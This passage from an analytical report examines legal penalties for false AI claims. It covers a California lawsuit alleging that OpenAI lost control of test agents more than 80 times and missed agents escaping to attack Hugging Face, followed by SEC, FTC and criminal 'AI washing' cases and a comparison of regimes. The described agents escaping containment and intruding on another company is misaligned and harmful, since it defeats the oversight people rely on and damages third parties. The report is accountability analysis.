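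On August 3, the Iowa attorney general and 14 other attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They demanded that the company preserve eleven categories of documents, including records of earlier intrusions and of staff concerns about testing. They also told it to stop the tests that prompted its models to attempt advanced attacks, and not to punish whistleblowers. The letter did not start a lawsuit.

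California went further. It served a subpoena at the end of September as part of what the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) calls a formal investigation. On November 16, it sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The heading of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites those two laws but not SB 53.

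The state's central allegation about honesty is that OpenAI falsely assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain its models. According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

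California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. If that is true, even an official with legal powers had trouble finding out what had happened. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident. The spokesperson added that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

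OpenAI might show that its staff sincerely believed the monitoring worked. That would help it under SB 53 only if the belief was also reasonable. It would help less under the Unfair Competition Law, because California courts don't require proof that a company intended to deceive. The older law could therefore be easier to use against a developer that was overconfident about its safeguards.

The older law may also allow a much larger penalty. It permits up to $2,500 per violation, so 80 violations would bring at most $200,000. But courts can count violations by the number of misleading communications. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on more than 240,000 violations at $1,250 each. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) notes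 that California is also seeking monetary damages and an order to stop the risky testing. Boone reports that the state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

Whatever the court decides, detection in this case depended heavily on the victim. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, which led to the investigation of OpenAI's claims. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker security, those claims might have gone unchallenged for much longer.

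### Penalties for invented or exaggerated AI

Regulators have had more success against "AI washing", in which a company invents or exaggerates its use of AI. In March 2024, the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over claims about AI it found to be false. They paid $225,000 and $175,000 without admitting or denying the findings. In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, which had said that its voice system removed the need for staff to take drive-through orders. In fact, most orders still needed human help. Presto paid no civil penalty, partly because of its poor finances.

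Some cases involving larger sums have led to criminal charges. Kubient, an advertising technology company, raised more than $33 million in two share offerings after overstating its revenue and misrepresenting tests of its AI fraud-detection tool. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced in 2025 to a year and a day in prison. In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million. They allege that he told investors the app used AI to complete purchases, when people in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing the work and the automation rate was effectively zero.

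The settlements were tiny compared with the amount Nate raised. Delphia's $225,000 was about 0.5% of it, and so small a penalty wouldn't deter a founder hoping to raise as much as Nate did. The SEC can ask a court for much more, including the return of profits and a fine as large as the gain. Together these would take twice the gain, which deters a lie only if the chance of detection is at least half. Dyck and colleagues estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected. The threat of prison may therefore provide much of the deterrence.

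The required state of mind depends on the charge. Prosecutors must prove intent for criminal fraud, and the SEC must show at least recklessness under its main anti-fraud rule. The SEC can bring some lesser charges for negligence, including the ones it brought against investment advisers. Advertising law is stricter, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) doesn't have to show that an advertiser meant to deceive.

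The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement. DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was 53% accurate on general text in independent tests, little better than guessing. Workado's 2025 settlement required it to stop making unsupported claims but didn't require it to pay anything.

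#### How common the practice is

Nobody knows how many such claims go unpunished. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) cites research that found a large gap between what companies said about AI and what they invested in it. The gap appeared in about 10.8% of quarterly observations of American public companies and 12% to 15% in China. The paper also cites research that found that exaggerated claims cluster just before companies issue shares, when companies gain most from being believed.

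The paper's data cover 88,412 quarterly observations of Chinese companies from 2019 to 2025. China's securities regulator confirmed violations in AI-related disclosures in 1,247 of these, or 1.4%. If every gap between talk and investment were a false claim, the regulator would have caught about one in ten, the rate often assumed in the running example. The comparison is rough because a company can talk a lot about AI and invest little without saying anything untrue.

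Wen and Guo built a system that compares companies' claims with images, videos and evidence that is expensive to fake, such as patents, job advertisements and computing equipment. In a study with 14 regulatory analysts, its reports cut the time to review a case by 43% and raised the share of violations that the analysts found by 28%. Such tools could make audits of capability claims cheaper. They would be much less useful for claims about danger, since a company's patents and job advertisements reveal little about whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

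#### Why claims about existing products are easier to disprove

The successful cases all concern facts that already existed when the company made its claim. An investigator can check whether software or people completed an order, and can rerun an accuracy test. Investigators can usually also consult payment records, computer logs and employees who know the answer.

A claim about a rare risk leaves no such record, and a year without a catastrophe does little to test it. The developer can also defend its figure as a sincere estimate, so the regulator may have to prove what the company's experts believed. Internal messages might show this, but the regulator could get them only from an insider or by subpoena.

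Some safety claims are easier to test. "We monitor our agents constantly during testing" describes a present practice, and logs can disprove it just as payroll records can disprove a claim of automation. California's complaint against OpenAI focuses on such assurances. Regulators could make risk claims easier to check by requiring developers to state the tests, safeguards and staffing each estimate depends on, and penalizing false statements about them.

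### How the regimes compare

Federal law could override the state laws on frontier AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. Colorado's experience suggests that litigation can delay enforcement before a final ruling. In April 2026, a federal magistrate judge barred the state from acting on alleged violations of its AI law while Elon Musk's xAI sought an injunction. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one in May.

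Congress had not overridden SB 53 by early December. Barmann reported in mid-November that a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The bill's effect on credibility would depend on whether it replaced state penalties with stronger ones or just removed them.

The table rates how well each regime would deal with a false safety claim by a leading developer. The ratings are judgements based on the laws' design, because courts have hardly tested any of them on such a claim. Illinois has no row of its own, but its audits should make detection better there than in California. "Room for silence" means how easily a developer could avoid a penalty by saying nothing.

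| Regime | Detection | Size of penalty | Protection against false alarms | Room for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Poor: depends mainly on insiders and published documents | Low: $1 million per violation | Strong: exempts sincere and reasonable statements | Moderate: reports are compulsory but can be thin |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Poor to fair: adds an oversight office | Low: $1 million, then $3 million | Probably strong: close to California's law | Moderate: similar reporting duties |
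| EU AI Act | Good: the Commission can demand information and test models | High for large companies: 3% of turnover | Fair: requires intent or negligence | Small when the Commission asks, large otherwise |
| State consumer-protection law | Fair: subpoenas help once suspicion exists | Uncertain: low per violation, but potentially hundreds of millions | Weak in California: no proof of intent needed | Large: few duties to volunteer safety information |
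| US securities law | Fair: investors, auditors and paid whistleblowers look for fraud | High: can match the gain, with prison for criminal fraud | Fair: fraud requires recklessness or intent, but some charges need only negligence | Moderate: half-truths are illegal, but private companies disclose less |
| US advertising law | Good for testable products, poor for rare risks | Low for a first offence | Fair: no proof of intent needed, but prior testing helps | Large: applies mainly to claims a company chooses to make |
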